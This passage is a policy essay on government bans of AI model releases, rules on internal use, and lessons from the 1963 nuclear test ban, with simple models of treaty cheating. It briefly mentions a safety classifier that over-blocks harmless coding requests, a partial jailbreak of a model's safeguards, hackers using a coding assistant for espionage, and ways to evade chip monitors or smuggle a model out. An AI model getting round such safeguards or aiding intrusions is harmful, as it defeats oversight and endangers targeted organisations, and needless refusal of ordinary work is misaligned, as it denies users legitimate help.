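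They had strong support for their view of what had triggered the ban. A model has to recognise insecure code to repair it, so a rule against finding flaws also stops it from fixing them. Anthropic tested the Amazon findings on older and weaker models, and all eight that it named produced the same demonstration of an exploit, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but anyone with access to those models and Amazon's report could check it.

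The broader argument is weaker. If Mythos models are not uniquely good at hacking, as the signatories also wrote, a security team that lost Fable 5 could have switched to GPT-5.5 and lost little. The loss could have done serious damage only if Fable 5 offered something other models lacked, which attackers would have wanted too. Customers had also been using Fable 5 for only three days, hardly long enough to build their work around it. The signatories did not say how many repairs the suspension delayed, and many of them work for companies that use or sell such tools.

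The government said little in its own defence. Lutnick did not explain the specific danger in his letter, but he cited a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds that the models' reported offensive abilities give that worry a factual basis, but it finds no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner in the world. Semafor reported another concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. The concern was reportedly about a South Korean telecommunications company. When the restrictions eased, a Commerce Department spokesperson pointed to how quickly the government had resolved the problem.

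Officials could have made a better case from Anthropic's own words. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model, which contradicts the security experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards, so someone who got past all of them could do what Anthropic trusts only selected partners to do. Anthropic also thinks someone will probably find such a universal jailbreak eventually, so an official who had just learned of a partial one had some reason to stop and check.

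But a check didn't require cutting off the whole world, including the partners who were using Mythos 5 for defence. On the evidence Anthropic has published, the ban removed only abilities that attackers could get elsewhere. It probably did defenders little harm because it was short. A long restriction would be worse for them, since attackers' models would keep improving while defenders waited.

To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Honest programmers still face these mistaken blocks every day after the ban, while an attacker using an open model isn't subject to the classifier.

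The experts added that the Chinese government probably has private abilities beyond anything published. They offered no evidence, though evidence of a hidden model would be hard to find. If they are right, this is the case in which restricting release harms defenders most, because it takes away tools that the hidden model's targets would use against it without depriving its owner of anything.

### Countries with no frontier developer

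A country with no frontier developer can lawfully get a frontier model only if the model is released. The United States could restrict Fable 5 and still have it, because Anthropic's computers are subject to American law. A French hospital or a Japanese power company lost access and had no say in when it was restored.

Project Glasswing had partners in more than 15 countries by June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the directive cut off these foreign cyber defenders, and that the first companies and agencies to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American. Semafor found that European officials and other allies were frustrated that they now depended on decisions in Washington. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted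 partner under the August framework. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

Britain had a little more influence than most countries because its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, at Anthropic's invitation. But such an invitation gives a country little influence if the company's own government can overrule it.

During the suspension, these countries still had access to Anthropic's older models, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open models. A government that fears another suspension has a reason to rely more on models it can download and keep, even if they are some months behind and come from China. An American restriction meant to keep a capability from China could therefore push American allies towards Chinese suppliers. A lasting release ban between states would remove this option too if it covered open models, leaving only countries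 with their own developers with frontier AI.

### What the law says about models that stay inside

Companies' internal use of AI models drew much more attention in 2026 because unreleased models caused security incidents outside the companies testing them. In November, an Anthropic spokesperson conceded that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Most existing rules, however, were written on the assumption that the danger begins when a product reaches customers. Kwon and Casper examined how the European Union, California and New York treated internal use as of January 2026.

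The EU's AI Act probably covers a model that a company uses only internally, though indirectly. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, including for its "own use". Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, apply when a company places the model on the market. Under an explanatory passage in the Act, a model should count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company that gives a model tools and access to its code has built such a system, so Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models in real use would fall under the Act.

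The Act exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. Kwon and Casper think using a model to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify, but they say key boundaries remain untested, so a company could argue otherwise.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both mention internal use, in nearly identical terms. Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must review those assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the length of time, or how much the company relies on the results.

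| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Probably, once the model is part of a working system | Yes, but the review before use applies only if the use is "extensive" | Same as California |
| What do regulators receive about a purely internal model? | Mainly a high-level description of the company's safety process | Confidential summaries of risk every quarter | Same as California |
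| Who decides whether a change to the model is big enough to report? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| When must the developer report a serious incident? | At any point in the model's life, released or not | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

Kwon and Casper's reading of the EU rules contains an unresolved tension. The code of practice, which spells out how developers can comply with the Act, requires detailed reports on a model's abilities when a company places it on the market. Kwon and Casper say that regulators won't get these reports for purely internal models. But if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, companies might have to file reports for those models too. A regulator or a court would have to decide whether they must.

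Internal models also change too gradually to trigger these rules. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further on its own code every day in February while connecting it to more tools. By March the model could be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to report. The company would eventually send a quarterly summary with its conclusions but not its test results, and neither state can independently verify it.

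A regulator has to know that a model exists before it can ask for details. New York partly solves this by making large developers register every two years, but the register lists companies, not the models they run. California has no register, but it protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a danger, which the New York law did not do as of January. A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights. Its main penalty is a ban on release, which would not affect a company that has no release planned.

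Regulators in some other dangerous industries don't wait for a product to reach the market. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit their trial plans before they test a medicine on people.

None of these rules would apply to a state's own secret model. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California and New York place their duties on developers, and no American state can regulate a federal intelligence agency. The executive order covers what developers offer to the government, not what agencies do with models they train themselves. If an agency borrows a model from a company, the company still has to report serious incidents, and in California its safety staff have some whistleblower protection. Neither rule would apply to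 a government that trained the model in its own laboratory.

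## A ban on the visible part: the 1963 test ban and a treaty on public deployment

A permanent release ban between rival states would be far more ambitious than the American measures of 2026, but nuclear arms control offers a partial precedent. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned the nuclear tests that they could detect from far away. They did not ban underground tests, and both superpowers kept testing new warheads for more than 25 years.

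### Why the treaty left out underground tests

In the 1950s the three nuclear powers tested most of their bombs in the open air. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. An American test in 1954 was as powerful as a thousand Hiroshima bombs. Its *fallout*, the radioactive debris from the explosion, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to one man's death. Public fear of fallout soon put pressure on every government that tested.

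The three governments first tried to ban all tests. In 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. But an underground explosion shakes the earth much as an earthquake does, and instruments could not always tell them apart. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit doubtful sites, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought the inspectors would be spies.

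For years the Americans demanded 20 inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. By April 1963 they were asking for seven, and President Kennedy would have considered five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, observes that both sides' numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. New American data had also hurt the talks by wrongly suggesting that explosions were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva experts thought.

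In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and quickly agreed on the rest. The treaty, reproduced in full in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions unless the radioactive debris crosses the testing country's borders. A party can leave with three months' notice. The treaty has no inspectors because all sides agreed they could monitor the three banned environments with their existing systems, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. After the signing, the Soviet Union withdrew even its offer of two or three inspection visits, according to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's official history.

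### What the treaty changed

The treaty's clearest success was in public health. UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016) estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and has since dropped by about 95%, to 0.005. Even the peak was about a twentieth of the dose people get from natural sources, but people downwind of the test sites received much more. A study cited by Burr and Montford tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s tests to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Some of the decline would have happened anyway as short-lived substances decayed, but further tests like those of 1961 and 1962 would have kept replacing them. UNSCEAR's *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* ranks 1961 and 1962 as the two heaviest years of testing by explosive power.

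The treaty did not reduce the number of tests. These totals come from the yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025):

| | Tests up to the end of 1963 | Tests from 1964 to 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 |
| Both | 568 | 1,177 |
| Average per year for both | 30 | 41 |

The treaty also did not stop the development of warheads. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, would support it only if the country ran "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, kept its weapons laboratories strong, stayed ready to resume atmospheric testing and improved its monitoring. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* quotes a Pentagon official who said in 1971 that without the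 underground tests, the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles would have been at best "a fraction as effective" against defended targets.

Burr and Montford judge the 1963 treaty a significant success for public health that also contributed to the arms race by making underground testing routine. Similarly, intelligence agencies and armed forces might agree to a ban on releasing AI models only in return for a larger internal programme.

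Kennedy also hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. India was the only country to carry out its first test in that decade, and only eight countries have ever announced a test. How much the 1963 treaty contributed is hard to tell. Underground tests cost more, which may have discouraged some governments, but a separate treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968.

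Some states never joined. France continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and China until 1980, according to *Long-range transport of radiocaesium derived from global fallout and the Fukushima accident*. The superpowers' underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders, which the treaty forbade if the gas carried debris. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" that spared both governments public criticism. Each could detect the other's possible breaches, but its own tests had leaked too.

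### Where the comparison with AI fails

Other countries can see the release of an AI model, like an atmospheric nuclear test, without the responsible state's cooperation. But a hidden model might be harming a rival every day by reading its messages or breaking into its power grid, whereas an underground test only improved a warhead that its owner hoped never to fire. A ban on releasing models would therefore leave states free to use a weapon in secret, not just to develop one as the 1963 treaty did.

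Underground explosions also produced a signal that scientists gradually learned to interpret. Their progress helped negotiators agree on a cap of 150 kilotons in 1974 and a complete ban in 1996, though the ban has never taken effect. A small cluster running a model produces no comparable signal. A very large training run uses enough electricity to attract attention, but inspectors can't assume that better instruments will eventually reveal every hidden model.

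The superpowers gave up fairly little under the 1963 test ban, because they could continue most of their weapons work underground. A state that stopped releasing models would lose sales, and its hospitals, factories and schools would have to do without those models. It would therefore need a stronger reason to sign a treaty banning release.

Countries outside an AI treaty would also do more damage than France and China did. The French and Chinese tests added fallout to the air but did not give anyone else a bomb. If one country outside a release ban published a frontier model's weights, anyone could download them. On the other hand, a ban that came early enough would prevent something irreversible, since nobody can recall a published model.

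Daley thinks arms control offers useful lessons about method but not strategy. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side accepted that the other could destroy it. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leading state would have no similar reason to hold back.

### Three treaty designs

A release ban is the easiest of the three designs to check, because a state cannot offer a model to the public without rivals finding out. The difficulty is deciding who counts as the public. If a state could share a model with all its employees and still call that internal use, a country with a large state-owned economy could spread the model through its banks, railways and factories, while a country with mostly private companies could not. The treaty would have to name the bodies that may use a model, or cap the number of users.

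A training limit covers secret models too, but inspectors have to find the chips. Daley examines a milder version, in which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. He considers training worth monitoring for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. But he points out that a model can gain new abilities from more computing at inference, without a new training run, and that inspectors have "information, not a warning" if they discover a run only after someone has copied the finished model.

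The third design is a rule on internal use. States could keep frontier models but would have to run them on monitored chips. In *Part III* of a study on security hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. The processor could report what the chip had done or block forbidden work. In one version, the first such chips would go to data centres that run only approved inference.

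This is the only one of the three that deals directly with a model a state already has, but is also the easiest to evade on a small scale. Aarne and Petrie note that a state needs many compromised chips to break a rule on developing AI, but only a few to break one on using it. Smuggling a model out of the monitored system might take only one compromised device.

They suggest inspecting one in a thousand finished chips, chosen at random, for tampering. If a state had sabotaged 1,000 chips at the factory, this check would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 100 sabotaged chips, the chance is about 10%. With 16, enough to run about 80 agents in the earlier example, it is under 2%. Other checks might catch some of these chips, but this one would miss any that the state tampered with later.

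Monitoring inference would also bring inspectors close to a state's secrets. Daley warns that even a sparse record of chip use can reveal how fast a laboratory works or how reliable a country's computing is, especially when a rival combines it with satellite images and hiring data. A state that fears this will share less, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand access. An intelligence agency would be even more reluctant to let a foreign power record when its codebreakers were busy.

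### How much depends on the word "deployment"

In *The rival AI deployment problem*, the researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a treaty on deployment that would cover much of what a release ban leaves out. He imagines a state that learns its rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The state can accept this, threaten sanctions or sabotage, or negotiate an agreement before the rival deploys. Belfield considers an agreement the least bad option. Under it, nobody would deploy a system until they could prove it was aligned, and the parties would also agree on its permitted uses. He expects most states to accept medical research and to reject promoting a narrow ideology. Physics research that might also lead to new weapons falls somewhere in between.

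Belfield takes "deployment" to mean roughly any use "in a way that affects the world". That includes starting a training run that will probably produce advanced AI, and acting on a system's recommendations, even if the system never leaves a sealed room. A general who moved a fleet because a hidden model advised it would have deployed the model, but would not have violated an ordinary release ban.

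| What the state does | Release ban | Training limit | Rule on internal use | Belfield's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a frontier model | Allowed | Banned above the limit | Allowed | Needs agreement if advanced AI is likely |
| Tests it in a sealed laboratory | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed on monitored chips | Allowed |
| Uses its ideas to build a successor | Allowed | Allowed until training exceeds the limit | Allowed only if the rule permits it | Needs agreement |
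| Acts on its reading of intercepted messages | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed only if the rule permits it | Needs agreement |
| Sells access to the public | Banned | Allowed if training was legal | Not covered | Needs agreement |

The broader definition closes the loophole but makes breaches much harder to prove. Inspectors can check whether a company sells access to a model, but they would struggle to find out why a commander moved a fleet. The commander could attribute the decision to a human analyst, as British intelligence attributed its decrypts to an invented spy.

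Belfield proposes monitoring computing power and AI experts, and suggests that states might warn each other before large training runs. He also suggests an international version of the locks that stop one person from using a nuclear weapon alone. Each state would give the other the power to block or halt certain computations. He admits it is unclear whether any of this would reassure the parties enough. He also assumes that each state knows how far its rival has got, which excludes a well-hidden model. If states could already see each other's programmes, much of the verification problem would disappear.

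### What a release ban would still do

A release ban would keep new models away from criminals, terrorists and states that could not build their own, provided nobody stole them. Even well-resourced attackers use public products. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, for 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. About four of the intrusions succeeded. Without such a product on sale, the group would have needed its own model.

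The ban would also stop a state from funding its programme by selling access. This would hurt companies and smaller states much more than a great power. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 100,000 chips cost about $3 billion, not counting buildings and electricity. A large intelligence budget could cover that over several years. The loss of user feedback would matter most in fields where mistakes are hard to notice.

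A ban on public deployment would make it harder for rivals to catch up by copying. Dodge and Hochberg say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained a model on the outputs of Western ones. A state training a model in secret would lose that shortcut, because its rivals would not be publishing outputs to copy. The ban would also protect the leader's own hidden model from copying, so it would help a state that was behind only if that state could make progress without copying.

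The largest loss to a state that kept its model secret would probably be economic. It could give the model to a few thousand analysts, but not to millions of engineers, doctors and shopkeepers without someone abroad noticing. If most of a model's value comes from widespread use, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, even a state that hid its model perfectly would lose most of that value under a release ban.

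A release ban would also make breaches easier to prove. A rival could buy a subscription and test the model, whereas proving a breach of a training limit might require finding a data centre and showing what happened inside it. The parties would need a way to tell new models from old ones that were still legal, such as a register of existing models and a shared set of tests. A government might weaken a new model and sell it as an old one, but it would then lose much of the benefit of releasing it. Proof of a breach doesn't guarantee that anyone will complain, as the superpowers' silence about leaking tests shows.

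### What it would leave alone or make worse

States could continue secret research, hacking and codebreaking under a release ban, and their targets would be worse off than they are today. Hospitals and power companies could not use new models to find flaws in their software before a state with a hidden model exploited them, and their tools would fall further behind that state's every year. An exception for defenders would help, but each new group with access would make the models easier to steal and the ban harder to police.

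A ban would also concentrate power within a country. A government that wants to spy on its critics normally needs many people to read their messages and follow their movements, and some of those people may refuse or talk to a journalist. A few thousand AI agents could do much of the reading. In 2026 Anthropic could still refuse to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, but a government with its own model would have no supplier to refuse it. If a company kept the only copy, a few executives would hold the same power. In either case, courts, newspapers and opposition parties would have only older models.

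A treaty could reduce this danger by giving judges, auditors and members of parliament access to the same models and to records of how officials used them. It would have to define them as permitted users, even though they work outside the agencies they supervise. A rule on internal use could limit surveillance directly, but it might concentrate power in a different way. Aarne and Petrie discuss a system in which AI chips stop working at full capacity unless certain states keep approving their software. A state that had bypassed the controls on its own chips could then refuse its approval and shut down everyone else's chips.

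Countries without a frontier developer would also object, because a release ban would let a few governments keep the best models while denying them to everyone else. China had a similar complaint in 1963. It was close to its first nuclear test, and its leaders saw the test ban as an attempt to isolate them. They refused to sign and tested a bomb the following year. Some countries would respond to a release ban by trying harder to build or steal a frontier model.

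The last danger is complacency. The Joint Chiefs worried in 1963 that the treaty would produce "euphoria" and make Americans less vigilant. Fallout had driven much of the campaign against testing, and once the superpowers moved their tests underground, the public had less to fear from each one. Journalists, researchers and voters similarly learn what AI models can do from public products. If those products stopped improving while secret models kept advancing, people might wrongly conclude that the danger had passed and stop asking for limits on secret use.

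### When cheating pays

A simple calculation shows why the share of a model's value that a state can get in secret matters so much. Let *V* be the model's full value to the state, *h* the share of it the state can get without releasing the model, *p* the chance that others catch it, and *C* the penalty if they do. If the state is considering whether to break a training limit, cheating pays when

*hV* > *pC*.

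Suppose the model's full value and the penalty are both 100 and the chance of detection is 0.3. The expected penalty is then 30, so the break-even share is 0.3.

| Share of value available in secret (*h*) | Gain from secret use | Expected penalty | Net result of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 30 | +30 |

To deter a state that can get 60% of the value in secret, the others would have to raise the chance of detection above 0.6 or the penalty above 200. These numbers are invented, and the share a state can get in secret will differ between uses such as codebreaking and economic growth. The formula assumes that the state keeps everything it gained before discovery. If it loses half of those gains on average when discovered, the break-even share rises to about 0.35.

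The risk of being caught also grows the longer a state cheats. A 10% chance of detection each year adds up to 27% over three years and 41% over five. But the Soviet biological weapons programme lasted more than 14 years under a treaty before a defector described it, and the punishment was mild. If the penalty is only 20, the break-even share falls to 0.06, and almost any secret use is worth the risk.

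Under a release ban, secret use is legal, so the state gets *hV* without risking a penalty. It breaks the ban only if it also releases the model. Release would gain it the remaining (1 − *h*)*V*, but others would almost certainly notice. With the same value and penalty, the state would gain 80 if *h* is 0.2 or 40 if *h* is 0.6, both less than the penalty of 100. The ban is therefore largely self-enforcing, provided the others do impose the penalty. It removes 80% of the model's value when *h* is 0.2 but only 40% when *h* is 0.6.

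### When cheating could win a race

The break-even model suits a state that wants a useful edge. Aarne and Petrie consider a state that hopes to win the whole AI race. In their model, two powers start out obeying an agreement, which is worth 1 to each of them. If one cheats and the other finds out, the agreement collapses and both race. The winner gets *W*, and the loser gets nothing. There is a probability *d* that the race ends in a catastrophe, such as a war or losing control of the AI, in which case both get nothing. If the first cheat's chance of winning is *q*, cheating does not pay as long as

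*W*(1 − *d*)*q* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating and that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%. The agreement is then stable if the cheat's chance of winning is below 0.74. A head start has to be large to make someone that confident, so they think quick detection could keep both sides honest. The result is sensitive to how much a state wants to win:

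| Value of winning (*W*) | Chance of catastrophe (*d*) | Cheating does not pay if the chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

Above a certain probability of catastrophe, cheating is never worthwhile, even for a state that is certain to beat its rival. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at 1/*W*, where *W* is the value of winning, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/*W*. If *W* is 1.5, the threshold is therefore 33%, not 67%.

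The model probably overstates somewhat how stable agreements are, because it treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather lose to other humans than to AI. If losing were worth 0.3, the threshold in their main example would fall from 74% to 68%. Racing is even more attractive to a state that believes the winner would leave it alone, because it has less to fear from defeat.

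The way a treaty is enforced also affects the first cheat's chance of winning. If inspectors only watch, everyone still has unrestricted chips, so the other side can respond quickly and that chance stays near one half, though the resulting race could be sudden and dangerous. Chips that block forbidden work make cheating harder, but a state that finds a way around the block will race against rivals whose chips are still restricted. Aarne and Petrie worry that a software flaw could let one state unlock huge numbers of chips at once.

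A release ban looks very stable in this model. Others would notice a forbidden release within days, so the cheating state would get little head start. With even odds of winning and a 10% chance of catastrophe, a state gains by breaking the ban only if winning is worth more than 2.2 times as much as cooperating. But a state could build up its lead legally through internal use and then withdraw. If an AI treaty copied the 1963 treaty's three months' notice for withdrawal, the state's rivals would have only that long to catch up with years of secret work.

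The same inequality indicates which states would sign. With Aarne and Petrie's example values, a state with an 80% chance of winning would not join an agreement, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it and cooperating only 1. They say such a state might still join, and it would if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%, or if its rival offered concessions that made up the difference.

### Whether China would sign and cheat

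Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether. They argue that China wants a treaty because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies comply while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They say China also wants one because it is behind in frontier models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They consider verification close to impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would have nothing to count. They want the United States instead to move as fast as it can and deny China chips, cloud access, manufacturing tools and talent.

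The legal difference is real. Anthropic switched off two models within hours of receiving a letter from the Commerce Secretary, and foreigners could see that it had. Outsiders would not know whether a Chinese military laboratory had obeyed a similar order. But Dodge and Hochberg support their claim about China's intentions mainly with its record on trade agreements, and their arms control examples are interwar Germany and the Soviet Union. This evidence is a reason for suspicion, but it is not enough to show that China would cheat however likely detection was and however heavy the penalty.

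China's shortage of chips also weakens their case against a training limit. A country short of computing power has less to spare for a secret frontier training run, though it could still keep or steal a model. A training limit doesn't require inspectors to know whether a model writes legal briefs or phishing emails, which they can't learn by counting chips. As Daley points out, a large training run is a visible industrial event whatever the model is later used for.

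American officials answered similar objections to the test ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the Soviet Union could develop important weapons parts in underground tests too small to detect. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, accepted that a treaty carried some risk but thought the country would be in greater danger without one. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had been willing to accept an imperfect inspection system as long as it discouraged cheating. By the same reasoning, an AI treaty should be compared with having no treaty, which would leave China without limits.

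Dodge and Hochberg would reply that export controls can hold China back without restricting the United States, but they describe those controls as leaky. Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. They also cite estimates that the West's control over key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Their policy and a training limit both require governments to know where the chips are, so better tracking would help either one. If the American advantage is shrinking, the United States might get better terms by negotiating now than later.

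Their argument about punishment is stronger. The powers that imposed the Versailles Treaty knew that Germany was violating it and did not stop the violations. Better sensors cannot solve that problem. Daley wants states to agree on consequences in advance, such as more intrusive inspections and then the loss of market access, but he concedes that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where there is none.

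Dodge and Hochberg's objections carry less weight against a release ban, because a Chinese company that published a forbidden model would reveal its own breach. The ban would also address one of their complaints, that Chinese developers copy American models, by leaving no new ones to copy. But American companies would lose the customers who help pay for their lead, while Chinese intelligence agencies could keep using whatever models they had.
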